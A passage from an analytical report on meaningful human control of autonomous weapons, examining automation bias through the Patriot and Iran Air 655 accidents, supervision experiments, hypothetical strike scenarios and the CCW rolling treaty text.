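| Moral buffer | The supervisor passes responsibility for the consequences to the machine | Asked to justify a strike, the supervisor can only answer that the system recommended it |

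*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) explains that people who over-trust a system may act on its wrong advice or fail to act because it gave no alert. An operator makes the first mistake by approving a strike on a tractor labelled "tank", and the second by overlooking a bus because the software has not marked it.

One bad decision is not enough to diagnose any of these problems, because a careful operator can also be unlucky. An investigator needs to know what information was available and whether the operator looked at it. The moral buffer is particularly hard to detect, and there is less evidence for it. Boulanin and colleagues take the idea from a 2006 article by Cummings, who suggested only that decision aids could "possibly" have this effect.

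### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

The American Patriot air-defence system has two modes. In semi-automatic mode, an operator must authorise each engagement. In automatic mode, the system fires unless an operator stops it, so it works as an autonomous weapon with a person on the loop.

Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years. His *Patriot Wars* (2017) traces Patriot's automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier system for intercepting nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot operates at lower altitudes, where objects are much easier to confuse, and the Army initially advised against using the automatic mode. The guidance changed after the 1991 Gulf War, in which crews used the mode against Iraqi missiles and the Army became very confident in it.

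On the night of 22 March 2003, a Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado that was returning to Kuwait from a mission over Iraq, killing both crew members. According to the British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the battery's crew saw a symbol on their radar display indicating that an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, was coming directly towards them. They sent the electronic query that friendly aircraft answer automatically, and got no reply. They had about one minute to decide, and they fired.

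The symbol was wrong because the system's criteria for anti-radiation missiles were so broad, covering types from all over the world, that a Tornado descending to land also fit them. The aircraft's identification equipment had probably lost power without warning its crew. The battery could have queried the aircraft with a second set of codes, but had not loaded them. The battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so its crew also lacked a wider picture of the airspace, which might have helped them.

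The British board of inquiry found that Patriot crews learned to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. Their training had focused on generic threats rather than on false alarms or the missiles Iraq had. If this crew had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed, but waiting could have killed them if the target had been a missile.

*Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004), an official American news story, attributes the misidentification to the Tornado's failed equipment. The British board lists this failure as one of eight contributory factors, five of which concern the Patriot battery. Both inquiries found that the Patriot crew had followed the rules of engagement. The crew were present and alert but provided almost no independent check on the system.

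After this accident, commanders wanted targets double-checked before any further engagement. According to Hawley, units left the system in automatic mode but put the launchers on standby, so that none could fire until someone made it ready. On 2 April, the system reported a ballistic missile that did not exist, apparently because of electromagnetic interference. The tactical director at battalion headquarters gave the order "Bring your launchers to ready", intending only to prepare. Because the batteries were in automatic mode, the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's seeker found a US Navy F/A-18 where the system had predicted the missile would be, and the pilot died.

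According to a press report of the official findings, reposted by the AI Incident Database, a battery instead mistook the jet itself for an Iraqi missile and notified headquarters, which then designated the jet's path as a missile track. In both accounts, the headquarters that should have provided a check acted on a missile that did not exist. Hawley's version also shows how a sensible extra safeguard can fail, because the second look worked only if the director knew which mode the batteries were in.

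Both accidents happened while many friendly aircraft were flying. The Defense Science Board (2005), which advises the US Secretary of Defense, counted nine engagements of Iraqi ballistic missiles in 30 days, eight of them successful and the ninth probably so. Coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties in the same period. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, there may have been millions of opportunities to misidentify a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error was likely to occur. Including the two accidents, 2 of the 11 engagements (18 per cent) hit friendly aircraft. The board thought that a largely automatic system with operators who trusted it suited a heavy missile attack, but not conditions with few missiles and many friendly aircraft.

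Boulanin and colleagues attribute both shootdowns to operators being out of the loop, while Hawley stresses over-trust. The Tornado case looks more like over-trust, although the crew had little information with which to check the symbol on the screen. Loss of awareness fits the F/A-18 case better, because the director either did not know or did not remember what the order would do.

The general who asked Hawley's laboratory to investigate described the job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley had warned of such accidents in a 1992 paper, so he is not a neutral witness. But the British inquiry and the Defense Science Board also criticised how crews learned to trust the system.

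### Iran Air Flight 655

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people on board. The captain decided to fire, so this was not an attack by an autonomous weapon. Boulanin and colleagues cite it as a famous example of under-trust. In Kahn and colleagues' account, the ship's combat system, Aegis, identified the aircraft as civilian, and the crew overruled it.

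The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts that claim. Aegis measured the aircraft's position, course, speed and altitude but could not identify its type, so the crew had no correct identification to reject. The chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, who reviewed the investigation, wrote that identifying the type was still a matter for human judgement.

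The crew misidentified the airliner early on. It took off from Bandar Abbas, which Iranian fighters also used, while the *Vincennes* was fighting Iranian gunboats. Its transponder sent a civilian-type code throughout the flight, but the sailor responsible for identification also picked up a military code that the crew associated with Iranian F-14 fighters.

The code probably came from a military aircraft on the ground. The sailor had selected the airliner on the display, but the device that read the codes did not automatically follow the selection and stayed pointed at the airfield for almost 90 seconds. The sailor reported a possible F-14, and most of the team accepted this. One officer jumped up and suggested it was a commercial aircraft, and the captain raised a hand to acknowledge the remark.

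According to the Aegis recordings, the aircraft climbed steadily and was at about 12,950 feet when the first missile left the ship. But in the last minute, the sailor coordinating tactical information reported that the aircraft was descending, and was shouting by the end. The officer in charge of air defence passed this on to the captain without checking the altitude on the screen in front of them, and later testified that they had no reason to doubt trusted colleagues. The captain had learned of the possible threat only three minutes and 40 seconds before deciding to fire, and was mostly occupied with the gunboats.

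Navy medical specialists suggested that the sailor had experienced "scenario fulfillment", in which people who are convinced that an attack is under way may unconsciously distort information that contradicts that belief.

Under-trust is a poor name for the crew's mistakes, though it is partly right. The investigators thought that the captain might not have fired if Aegis had been the only source of information, so the crew relied too little on accurate data. But nothing in their testimony suggests that they thought Aegis was inaccurate. One sailor apparently misread or misreported the display, and a senior officer trusted that sailor's spoken report. The crew also relied too much on the separate equipment that picked up the military code. Calling this under-trust could lead to the wrong remedy, since assuring the crew that Aegis was reliable would probably have changed nothing.

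The investigators recommended several more specific changes:

- Engineers should consider showing altitude on the large shared screen, which could not display it in real time.
- They should look for a way to make the code reader follow the selected aircraft.
- Crews should practise with airliners mixed in among attackers.

The frigate *Sides* was nearby but was not fighting the gunboats. Several of its crew saw the aircraft climbing, and some identified it as a pilgrimage flight. They say they told an officer, but he did not recall hearing this. The captain judged the aircraft to be no threat to the *Sides*. The comparison is imperfect because the aircraft was not heading straight for the *Sides*, but it suggests that people could read the situation correctly when less was happening around them.

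The reviewers disagreed about how much the false altitude reports mattered. The general in charge of US Central Command thought the last report might have been pivotal, while the chairman of the Joint Chiefs doubted that altitude alone would have been decisive. The military, which was investigating itself, concluded that nobody on the ship was culpable.

Military inquiries can also wrongly blame the person nearest the controls. In the F/A-18 case, an Army board recommended a reprimand for the tactical director, a recommendation Hawley considered unfair hindsight. *Machine Failing* (2024) argues that flawed procurement and software development contribute to such accidents. It covers the Patriot and *Vincennes* cases and the 2017 collision of the destroyer *John McCain*, in which ten sailors died. The Navy initially blamed the *McCain*'s crew, but later investigations pointed to problems with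 the ship's navigation software.

### Experiments on automation bias

Much of the early research came from civilian aviation. Boulanin and colleagues cite a 1993 article by Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh on complacency in people who monitor automation. They summarise later research as showing that the more reliable people think a system is, the less they monitor it, especially when they have other tasks. Kahn and colleagues quote a 2016 review by Lyell and Coiera, which similarly found that people made significantly more automation-bias errors with a system that was always highly accurate than with one whose accuracy varied.

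People may therefore supervise a weapon less well as it makes fewer mistakes, although the number of mistaken strikes can still fall. Suppose, with invented figures, that a system makes ten mistakes in 100 target selections and its supervisor catches seven. An improved system makes two mistakes in 100, and its less attentive supervisor catches one. The share of mistakes caught falls from 70 to 50 per cent, but the number of mistaken strikes falls from three to one. A commander who kept assuming that the supervisor catches 70 per cent of mistakes would be overconfident.

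*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), the largest study of the problem in a security setting, surveyed 9,000 adults, 1,000 in each of nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Participants tried to identify aircraft, received advice from either an algorithm or a human analyst, and could then change their answers. Switching from a correct answer to the algorithm's wrong one shows automation bias, while keeping a wrong answer despite the algorithm's correct advice shows algorithm aversion.

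Horowitz and Kahn found that people with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to the algorithm. Those who knew a little tended to over-trust it, and the bias levelled off among those who knew the most. The results also depended on the difficulty of the task, people's general trust in AI, and whether the adviser was described as highly competent.

If the same holds for soldiers, a short introduction to AI could make them worse supervisors than no introduction. The study does not prove this, because its participants already had different levels of knowledge about AI, and those who knew a lot may also have differed in other ways.

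In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy. Of the 529 cadets invited from a compulsory course, 236 completed the survey, taking a median of 12 minutes. Compared with 702 people of similar age and education from the earlier survey, the cadets were less prone to automation bias and better at matching their trust to the quality of the advice.

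This result is encouraging, but training may not explain it. The public had answered at least two years earlier, when fewer people had used modern AI systems. The cadets were also volunteers from one country, while the public sample covered nine. Kahn and colleagues say that they cannot definitively show that training made the difference. The cadets had no missile coming towards them, so their position was very different from that of the crew in Kuwait.

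### Approving targets that software proposes

Decision-support systems are not autonomous weapons, because people decide on each attack, but they raise the same question of whether those people really check.

Israel has used two such systems, Gospel and Lavender, in Gaza. Early press reports claimed that officers had only seconds to decide on a target Lavender generated. Kahn and colleagues think this is probably incorrect. Drawing on a 2024 report by the journalist Dwoskin, they attribute the pattern of strikes to the level of confidence Israeli commanders were willing to accept. The Israeli military describes Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, not a list of people approved for attack, and says its analysts must examine each target independently.

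The two explanations call for different remedies. If officers approve targets within seconds, they need more time and better information. If commanders have deliberately accepted low confidence in targets, even a careful officer with plenty of time will approve many mistaken strikes, because the standard allows them. Even if commanders made that choice, the individual reviews may still have been rushed. How long officers typically spent on each target in Gaza remains disputed.

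Even less is known about the strikes on Iran in 2026. According to Kahn and colleagues, US Central Command reportedly made extensive use of the Maven Smart System, which combines data from many sources and helps to identify targets. Information reportedly reached senior commanders in minutes instead of the hours or days it used to take, which helped the United States to attack thousands of targets in a short time. This speed does not establish that approval was nominal, because it does not show how long anyone considered each target. US policy requires human oversight of the use of force, but that requirement does not show how closely people examined each target.

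Before the war, an American unit of 20 people using Maven matched the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 people in Iraq in 2003. Many of those 2,000 were presumably doing work that software does well, but some may also have noticed mistakes. An army that removes them needs to know who will notice mistakes in their place.

### What improves supervision

Training has the most support as a way to improve supervision, although much of the evidence comes from accidents and expert judgement. Hawley recommends teaching crews that the system is fallible and giving them difficult, unfamiliar cases, instead of the "rote drills" that an Army board criticised after 2003. The Army has since added incidents like the two shootdowns to its training, and instructors show operators how to question the system's classifications.

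By 2017, however, the Army had not substantially lengthened the training, and operators still moved to other jobs before they became fully proficient. Hawley writes that errors like those of 2003 still occurred in tests, particularly when events did not follow the script. Crews also have to keep practising, since unused skills fade. Puscas adds that if the software continues to learn, operators need further training to keep their understanding of it up to date.

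Giving supervisors an active task may also help. Boulanin and colleagues cite a British military study reporting that people are far more engaged when they search for a defined object or look for anomalies. For example, an operator might have to find evidence against each proposed target before the system accepts an approval. But the task has to concern the target. The captain of the *Vincennes* was extremely busy with gunboats when his ship shot down an airliner.

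Dividing the work among several people helps only if they check things separately. If two people each miss 30 per cent of mistakes independently, only 9 per cent of mistakes will get past both, but if the second person repeats what the first said, the figure stays at 30. On the *Vincennes*, three other crew members supported the report that the aircraft was descending, and investigators could not establish whether they had reached that conclusion independently. The captain had also moved the most experienced air-defence coordinator to another role and left a less experienced officer as coordinator, which removed a possible double check.

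A display is well calibrated if the confidence it shows matches how often the system is right, so about nine in ten targets shown at 90 per cent should be genuine in conditions like those of the attack. Calibration is hard because the right figure depends on what else is in the area. A Patriot display calibrated for a massed missile attack would have been badly wrong over Iraq, where friendly sorties outnumbered the missiles Patriot engaged by more than 4,000 to one. Moving important information to where people will see it, as the *Vincennes* investigators proposed for altitude, is simpler and addresses a known cause of error. But their recommendation was based on one accident rather than on a trial showing that crews make fewer mistakes with the new screen.

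### What a commander may assume

A commander may reasonably expect a well-trained supervisor to catch some mistakes if the supervisor has enough time and a source of information other than the weapon's own classification. The commander has less reason to expect this if the supervisor has other work to do or has never practised with false alarms. Hawley considers an automated system with an inadequately trained crew to be, in practice, fully automated. A commander with such a crew should plan the attack as if nobody were supervising the weapon.

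The supervisor may also make the same mistakes as the weapon. Fog that leads the software to classify a tractor as a tank may mislead a person watching the video in the same way, so the commander cannot multiply the two error rates to estimate how often both will be wrong.

Commanders can test a crew by inserting false targets into an exercise without warning and counting how many of the resulting attacks the crew stops. This would measure supervision better than a certificate or an operator's years of service, but it takes many trials to justify much confidence. If a crew stops all 20 attacks in an exercise, and the trials are independent, its true failure rate could still be almost 14 per cent at the 95 per cent confidence level. The crew also knows it is an exercise, and will probably be more suspicious than on the tenth quiet night of a deployment. If an attack is acceptable only because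 somebody will notice a minibus in time, a perfect score on 20 trials is not enough to justify launching it.

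## Combining the three controls in particular attacks

If a commander doubts that the supervisor will notice a minibus in time, soldiers can close the road, or planners can shorten the search so that the munition encounters fewer vehicles. Boulanin and colleagues make the general point that where one type of control is inadequate or hard to apply, the others may become more important. For example, a crew with no time to veto individual shots needs to be stricter about where it switches the weapon on.

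They are less consistent about how far such exchanges can go. In one passage they call for a combination of all three types "in all foreseeable scenarios". Elsewhere they write "most", and accept that a weapon used only against objects might occasionally need no live supervision. The weaker claim fits existing practice better. According to the ICRC's expert meeting report *Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2016), navies cannot communicate with certain torpedo-firing mines after laying them, so nobody can call off an attack.

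### A model for choosing the mix

Boulanin and colleagues' model for choosing controls starts from the characteristics of the weapon, the environment and the users. Planners look at the weapon's targets, effects, mobility, sensors and complexity, and at how long it will operate. They consider how predictable, observable, controllable and adversarial the environment is. They also consider the users' physical and mental abilities, their knowledge of the system, and how many of them share control.

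These characteristics matter mostly in combination. The weapon and the environment together determine how predictable the effects are, so the effects of a radar-seeking munition may be predictable over a desert but much less so over a city. Users' awareness of the situation depends on both the environment and their own abilities. For example, a crew may know the city well but understand the munition less well because they received it only last week.

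Planners first work out how much human control the attack needs, given the weapon and the environment, and then whether the available people can exercise it. If not, they have to set tighter limits on the weapon or the environment, or attack in another way. Adding people may not help. Boulanin and colleagues warn that dividing up the roles can dilute control, as might happen if a navigator and a targeting operator each expect the other to stop a bad strike.

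The model lists the factors to consider but does not weight them. A commander cannot use it to work out how many extra minutes a roadblock would justify letting the weapon search, and a commander in a hurry can usually describe at least one control as strong.

In *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems*, Amoroso and Tamburrini (2021) propose firmer if-then rules that set the level of human control required under given conditions. The conditions cover what the weapon is for, where it operates and how it works. By default, they would have a person choose every target, and the rules would set out the agreed exceptions.

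Amoroso and Tamburrini reject any single formula for all weapons. In their view, the Dutch government's position that control at the planning stage can be enough requires too little control over loitering weapons after launch. But a ban on all autonomy would outlaw ship-defence guns, whose use against incoming missiles has caused little controversy. Their rules would make it harder for commanders to rationalise an attack, although states would first have to agree on each exception. The two approaches are compatible, since agreed rules could set a minimum level of control and commanders could use the 2020 model to decide when an attack needs more.

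### What a commander inherits from designers and reviewers

The table adapts and extends Boulanin and colleagues' division of the controls by stage. Deployment covers training and mission planning, and use begins at activation.

| Control | In design | In deployment | In use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Settings | Engineers limit target types and build in timers, boundaries and fail-safes | Planners set the target type, area and duration | Operators can change the limits only if the weapon has a working link |
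| Environment | Testers establish where the weapon works reliably | Planners survey the area and choose the place and time | Soldiers keep watch and keep civilians out |
| Supervision | Engineers build the link, the display and the stop control | Instructors train the crew; planners decide who may stop an attack | Operators watch and intervene |

At short notice, a commander can send soldiers to close a road but cannot add a radio to a munition. For example, according to Amoroso and Tamburrini, an early version of the British Brimstone missile worked only in an autonomous mode, which was incompatible with the rules of engagement in Afghanistan. The Royal Air Force had to order an urgent modification so that a person could select the target with a laser.

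Legal review is supposed to catch such problems earlier. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I requires a state that studies, develops, acquires or adopts a new weapon to determine whether international law would prohibit its use "in some or all circumstances". The word "some" matters for autonomous weapons because a reviewer might approve a munition without a recall function for the open sea but not for inhabited land, and commanders would then have to follow that restriction.

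Boulanin and colleagues want lawyers involved while engineers are still designing the weapon. If the legal review finds that someone must be able to intervene, the engineers have to build a display that makes intervention possible. They can then test it in user trials. Suppose crews in a trial need 40 seconds to understand a proposed strike and stop it, but have only 20. The engineers can lengthen the delay before a strike, or the reviewer can assess the weapon as though it had no supervisor.

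Boulanin, Bruun and Goussac set three conditions for lawful use that could also guide a review. Users must be able to foresee the weapon's effects, limit them as the law requires, and trace them to the people responsible. The last condition affects the weapon's design, because without a record of its settings or the operator's commands, investigators may be unable to tell whether a planner drew the wrong search area or the weapon went outside the correct one.

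Reviewers have had little agreed guidance on testing. A speaker at the ICRC meeting in 2016 said there were no standard methods for testing autonomous weapons in legal reviews. In a different session, one speaker said that civilian robotics had no standard methods either, and another thought it might be easier to assess the reliability of a single function than of a whole system. But a commander relies on the whole system. Engineers may test the recognition software in fog and the radio link under jamming without finding out how the whole system behaves when the link fails in fog.

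Fictional cases are one way to examine such combinations. Participants in the workshop behind Boulanin and colleagues' report worked through scenarios on land, at sea and in the air. According to TRANSCEND Media Service (2026), UNIDIR published a compendium of scenarios in July 2026. The four cases below are invented, but the weapons in them have features of real ones.

### A ship under missile attack

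In this example, a warship 200 kilometres from land has an automatic gun that fires at small, fast objects heading towards it. Besides describing a missile, the gun's settings can limit where it fires. Like the C-RAM, a land-based relative of the Phalanx ship gun, it constantly receives the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft, uses them to work out zones in which it may fire, and fires rounds that self-destruct if they miss.

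The environment is favourable because the radar shows no other ships nearby and the navy has warned civilian traffic. Supervision is the weakest control because the crew can turn the automatic mode on and off but has no time to veto a particular interception when the missile is fast.

The commander can still justify the attack. An incoming missile is a military objective by nature, and there are no civilians nearby whom stray rounds or debris could hit. As precautions, the crew has checked the air traffic and activated the gun only because an attack is likely. The settings and the environment can compensate for weak supervision here because they have removed most of the problems a supervisor would watch for.

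Now suppose that the ship is in a harbour, with blocks of flats behind the quay. The missile is still a lawful target, so the assessment of distinction does not change. Proportionality becomes much harder to judge, since debris may fall on people's homes and nobody can weigh that risk in the seconds before impact. The commander has to weigh it before switching the gun on, and might prevent the gun from firing towards the flats. Some risk to residents may be proportionate if a missile strike on the ship would kill the crew.

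A speaker at the 2016 meeting said that nobody had reported civilian harm from C-RAM in 11 years. That is encouraging, but the lack of reports does not show where the debris fell.

### A radar-hunting munition near a town

An army launches a munition similar to the Harpy against an enemy air-defence radar. Amoroso and Tamburrini report that a newer version, the Harpy NG, can search for up to nine hours. The army's planners limit the search to one hour and the target library to military radars.

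The enemy holds the ground, so the attackers cannot close roads or put up barriers. Photographs taken that morning show the radar on a bare hill, three kilometres from the nearest houses. Nobody can supervise the munition after launch.

If the radar is a fixed installation, the commander has a reasonable case for attacking. The signal identifies a military object, and the photographs show that a small explosion on the hill would be unlikely to hurt civilians. Precautions include using recent photographs, setting a short time limit and considering other weapons. The ICRC's 2016 report lists a related munition, the Harop, that can attack either autonomously or by remote control. If the army has a Harop available that would work as well, the duty to minimize civilian harm may require the commander to use it under remote control.

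The answer changes if the radar is mounted on a truck. The radar would still be a military objective, but the commander assessed a strike on a bare hill, and the munition might now hit the truck beside a school. At 30 kilometres per hour, the truck could reach the houses in six minutes, so cutting the search from an hour to ten minutes would not solve the problem.

A better solution is to end the search area well short of the town, so that the munition cannot follow the truck there. This setting makes up for the army's lack of control over the environment, but it has a military disadvantage, because the radar crew can drive into the town and keep transmitting. The law forbids the enemy to use civilians as a shield, but even if the enemy does so, the attacker must still take them into account.

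### A drone that loses its link over farmland

In Ukraine, jamming often cuts the connection between a drone and its pilot. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator and now an analyst for a Ukrainian drone regiment, describes a common response in HuffPost's *Ucrania combate con drones que siguen solos hasta el objetivo*. The pilot finds a target on the video feed and marks it, and the software keeps following that object if the link fails in the last seconds of the flight. The link can also fail without jamming. For example, the Hornet attack drone communicates through a Starlink terminal, whose antenna can lose contact with the satellites in a steep dive.

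According to the website Trench Art, such guidance reached small quadcopters on a large scale in 2025 and longer-range fixed-wing drones in 2026. The Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* reports that Russian developers describe their Tyuvik drones similarly, saying that operators determine the targets and the drones then strike autonomously.

Like the gunner's guided missile, a drone that follows a target its pilot has marked is not an autonomous weapon, because a person chose the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini extend this reasoning to groups of weapons. If a commander fires a salvo at a particular line of tanks, and the missiles coordinate so that no two hit the same one, people have still chosen the targets. But if a missile such as the Brimstone searches for vehicles inside a designated area, its software selects the targets.

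A person who chooses a target can still misidentify it. Reuters' *Ukrainian Drones Use AI to Hit Targets Despite Jamming* (2025) describes a 20-kilometre strike on "what appeared to be a Russian tank". The pilot said the strike would have been impossible without the software's help.

An expert quoted in *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article by the Ukrainian news agency UNN, describes a different arrangement, in which the pilot guides the drone to the target area and, if contact fails, the drone searches for the target and identifies it without further help. The drone then becomes an autonomous weapon in mid-flight. The expert warns that errors on a long independent flight could endanger civilians or friendly troops.

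It is unclear how often drones in Ukraine select their own targets. Zhluktenko says that people remain significantly involved in all the systems now in use, especially in choosing targets. A National Guard programmer quoted in Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer* likewise describes "task-level autonomy", such as tracking and guidance in the final approach. A ministry description in Euromaidan Press' *How Ukraine is integrating AI into its long-range drone strike system* (2026) is more ambiguous, because it describes software identifying military equipment on video during the final approach without making clear whether a person has already chosen the target. All these accounts come from people or institutions on one side of the war, and none includes a count of actual strikes.

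A hypothetical attack illustrates the difference. A drone searches ten square kilometres of farmland for armoured vehicles, with a limit of 15 minutes. Footage from an hour earlier showed no civilians near the enemy positions, but it is harvest time and the attackers do not control the roads. The pilot supervises by video, checks a tank and its surroundings, and marks the tank. Jamming cuts the link when the drone is 600 metres from the tank. Flying at 30 metres per second, the drone hits it 20 seconds later.

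The commander can say that a person verified the target and looked for civilians around it. Nobody could have suspended the attack in the last 20 seconds, but the same is true of many ordinary missiles.

Suppose instead that the link fails before the pilot has marked anything, and the drone keeps searching. In 15 minutes it could fly 27 kilometres, back and forth across the fields. Distinction depends on the target profile and how many tractors are in the area, as in the earlier calculation of the share of correct engagements. The proportionality assessment relies on old footage, and nobody can suspend the attack. A commander could hardly be reasonably certain of the effects on farmland at harvest time.

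The drone should therefore abort unless a person has already marked a target. The enemy could then defeat a drone by jamming it before a target is marked, but much of the military benefit would remain, because Zhluktenko says that pilots often lose the signal shortly before impact. A speaker at the ICRC's 2016 meeting was stricter when asked about an automatic defence system on an uncrewed vehicle, saying that nobody should use it where communications are unreliable and that an operator who let it continue after losing contact would be accountable. If armies applied that advice to attack drones, they could not use this guidance in the conditions for which they want it.

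Planners also have to define what counts as a lost link. Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine's terminal guidance FPV drone bypasses Russian jamming in new footage* describes an intercepted video in which a drone loses its signal several times. A drone that aborted at every brief interruption would rarely reach a target, while one that waited a minute before aborting might search unsupervised for most of that minute. One solution is to let the drone keep flying during an interruption but prevent it from attacking anything new until the pilot reconnects.

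### An anti-personnel weapon in a street

Soldiers put an automatic gun on a roof and set it to fire at anyone carrying a rifle. The settings are tight, limiting the gun to 50 metres of one street for ten minutes. The environment is much less favourable, because people still live on the street and the soldiers cannot see who is behind the doors. Nobody supervises the gun while it is active.

The commander cannot say that everyone who matches the profile will be a lawful target. A police officer or a shopkeeper guarding the premises might carry a rifle, and a soldier might be trying to surrender while holding one. Bullets may also pass through doors and injure people the sensor has not detected, so the commander cannot estimate the civilian harm from each shot. The duty to suspend an attack has little practical effect if nobody is watching the attack.

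The ICRC (2026) adds that anti-personnel autonomous weapons could violate the ban on denying quarter, which forbids fighting on the basis that there will be no survivors. An army that covers a street with a gun that cannot recognise surrender may come close to doing this, even if nobody orders it.

A speaker at the 2016 meeting raised a serious counterargument. In the battle of Fallujah in 2004, US Marines had a split second to tell civilians from fighters. The speaker suggested that a machine could wait longer for further signs before firing. Its designers can allow this delay because the machine has no life to lose. But the extra time helps only if the software can interpret what happens during it, and a human operator in a safe place can wait just as long.

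If the gun cannot fire until an operator watching live video has assessed the person and authorised the shot, it is remote-controlled. The Israeli Sentry Tech, one of the existing sentry guns that need human authorisation, works much like this. The commander can then say that someone assessed each target and looked for bystanders, but this is true only if the operator has a clear picture and enough time.

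The operator can also choose not to shoot someone they could lawfully kill, such as a terrified conscript running away. Boulanin and colleagues regard this freedom to show mercy as an ethical reason for human control, separate from the legal reasons. Programming the gun to hold fire when it detects a white flag would not preserve this freedom, because the gun would still fire at anyone who matched the target profile and had no flag.

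### Whether settings can replace supervision

In the street case, tighter settings could only partly make up for the missing supervisor. If the soldiers evacuated every resident, most of the danger to civilians would be gone, but an enemy soldier could still surrender. Limiting the activation to ten seconds would not solve this problem, since a soldier can drop a rifle in a moment. Limiting the area to one doorway would not solve it either, because the soldier standing there may be the one who surrenders.

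Against human targets, limits tight enough to replace supervision seem to leave the weapon with no real selection to make. If the limits on the gun keep shrinking, it might be active for only one second, against one soldier whom an operator has just seen shooting. Continuous supervision would then add very little, but the operator would already have chosen the target. Amoroso and Tamburrini similarly conclude that "boxed autonomy", meaning reliance on limits set before activation, is insufficient unless the limits on space and time are so severe that targeting decisions can reliably be traced to people.

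Objects differ from people as targets because a missile cannot surrender and a fixed radar does not become a civilian object when its operator is wounded. But a target profile for objects can still endanger people. A tank has a crew, whose members may try to surrender, and Boulanin and colleagues note that attacks on inhabited vehicles and buildings can raise ethical concerns like those about attacks on people. An attack on a missile therefore needs less supervision than an attack on a crewed tank, even though both targets are military objectives by nature.

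One control can replace another only if it deals with the same danger. A roadblock that keeps farmers away from a tank can protect them in place of a supervisor, but it doesn't protect the crew inside. Planners who assume that two strong controls make up for a weak one can miss a danger that only the weak one addressed.

### Controls that fail together

Even controls that address the same danger may offer less protection than they appear to. Suppose, using invented figures, that a strike harms a passing family only if the settings, the lookouts and the supervisor all fail, and that each fails one time in ten. If the failures are independent, all three will fail together in one of every 1,000 attacks on average.

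Now suppose that the enemy jams one attack in five, cutting off both the lookouts' radios and the supervisor's link. In those attacks, only the settings protect the family. The overall rate of harm rises to about one in 48 attacks, roughly 21 times what the commander expected. A second supervisor on the same link would not help in the jammed attacks.

Jamming can also make the settings less effective. A munition must know its position to stay inside its search area, so if its satellite navigation is jammed, it may fly over the town that the planners excluded. Some Ukrainian drones avoid this by comparing what their cameras see with stored satellite images, according to the ministry description reported by Euromaidan Press. But if a drone uses the same camera to recognise targets, fog could make it worse at both navigation and target recognition.

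The enemy is most likely to use jamming near its own forces, where an attacker can seldom close roads or post lookouts. Supervision and control over the environment will therefore often be weak at the same time. Boulanin and colleagues recommend stricter settings as a safeguard against jamming. These will help if they need no outside signal, like a timer or a small warhead, but a boundary that depends on satellite navigation is less reliable.

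A user's mistaken belief can also undermine several controls. Kwik (2022), in *A Practicable Operationalisation of Meaningful Human Control*, treats awareness of the weapon and the situation as the basis for choosing a weapon, limiting the context of its use and predicting its effects. Suppose a commander believes that a munition attacks only tanks, when it also attacks vans. The commander may then set all three controls wrongly, by allowing the munition too large an area, leaving a road open to delivery vans, and telling the supervisor to watch for people near tanks.

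Before launch, planners can test a combination of controls by assuming that the communications link and satellite navigation have both failed, then working out what the weapon could still hit if limited only by its target profile, timer, fuel and warhead. If it could hit a road full of refugees, the attack depends on controls that the enemy can disable.

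## How states have written the controls into rules

States first wrote about these controls in terms so general that a government could accept them without changing how its forces use a loitering munition. Under the third of the CCW expert group's 2019 guiding principles, human–machine interaction should ensure that a weapon's use complies with international law. This interaction can take various forms at various stages of the weapon's life, and its extent should depend on the weapon and the operational context.

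The group's 2023 report was more specific, calling on states to limit, when necessary, the types of target a weapon can engage and the duration, geographical scope and scale of its operation, and to train operators. It also affirmed that "control" is needed to comply with the law but did not specify human control, and delegates were still arguing about that omission three years later.

In November 2023, the CCW's members asked the group to formulate "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature" (quoted in UN 2025). This meant states would draft the possible contents of a treaty without agreeing to adopt one. The Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch chaired this work from 2024 to 2026 and proposed the successive drafts known as the rolling text.

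### The draft of December 2025

The Group of Governmental Experts began its final year with the 18 December version of its *Rolling text* (2025). The draft would prohibit using an autonomous weapon if its effects cannot be anticipated and limited as IHL requires in the circumstances. It also provides that "context-appropriate human judgement and control" is needed to comply with the law, and lists measures states should take to ensure it. The table sorts the main measures by kind of control and adds the provisions on interfaces and training from another part of the draft.

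| Kind of control | Measure in the December 2025 draft | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Weapon parameters | Limits on target types, duration, geographical scope and number of engagements | How strict the limits must be |
| Weapon parameters | No significant change of mission parameters by the system without human intervention | Which changes are significant |
| Weapon parameters and environment | A defined perimeter, and use only against military objects | Whether anyone must check for civilians or keep them out |
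| Weapon parameters or human–machine interaction | Timely deactivation "and/or" self-destruction, self-deactivation or self-neutralization | Whether a person can stop the weapon |
| Human–machine interaction | Understandable interfaces, instructions and training | Whether anyone must watch during the attack |

The measures on the weapon's settings are the most detailed, but they contain no numbers. The 1996 mines protocol requires scattered anti-personnel mines to self-destruct within 30 days and sets a maximum failure rate, whereas the December draft calls only for some limit on duration. A tank-hunting munition with one warhead, a search area of forty square kilometres and a two-hour limit would fit the wording, and a version that searches for ten days might too. The stronger constraint is the purpose of the limits, which is to let the people responsible adequately anticipate and control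 the weapon's effects. Commanders therefore have a list of settings to consider but must still work out how strict each one should be.

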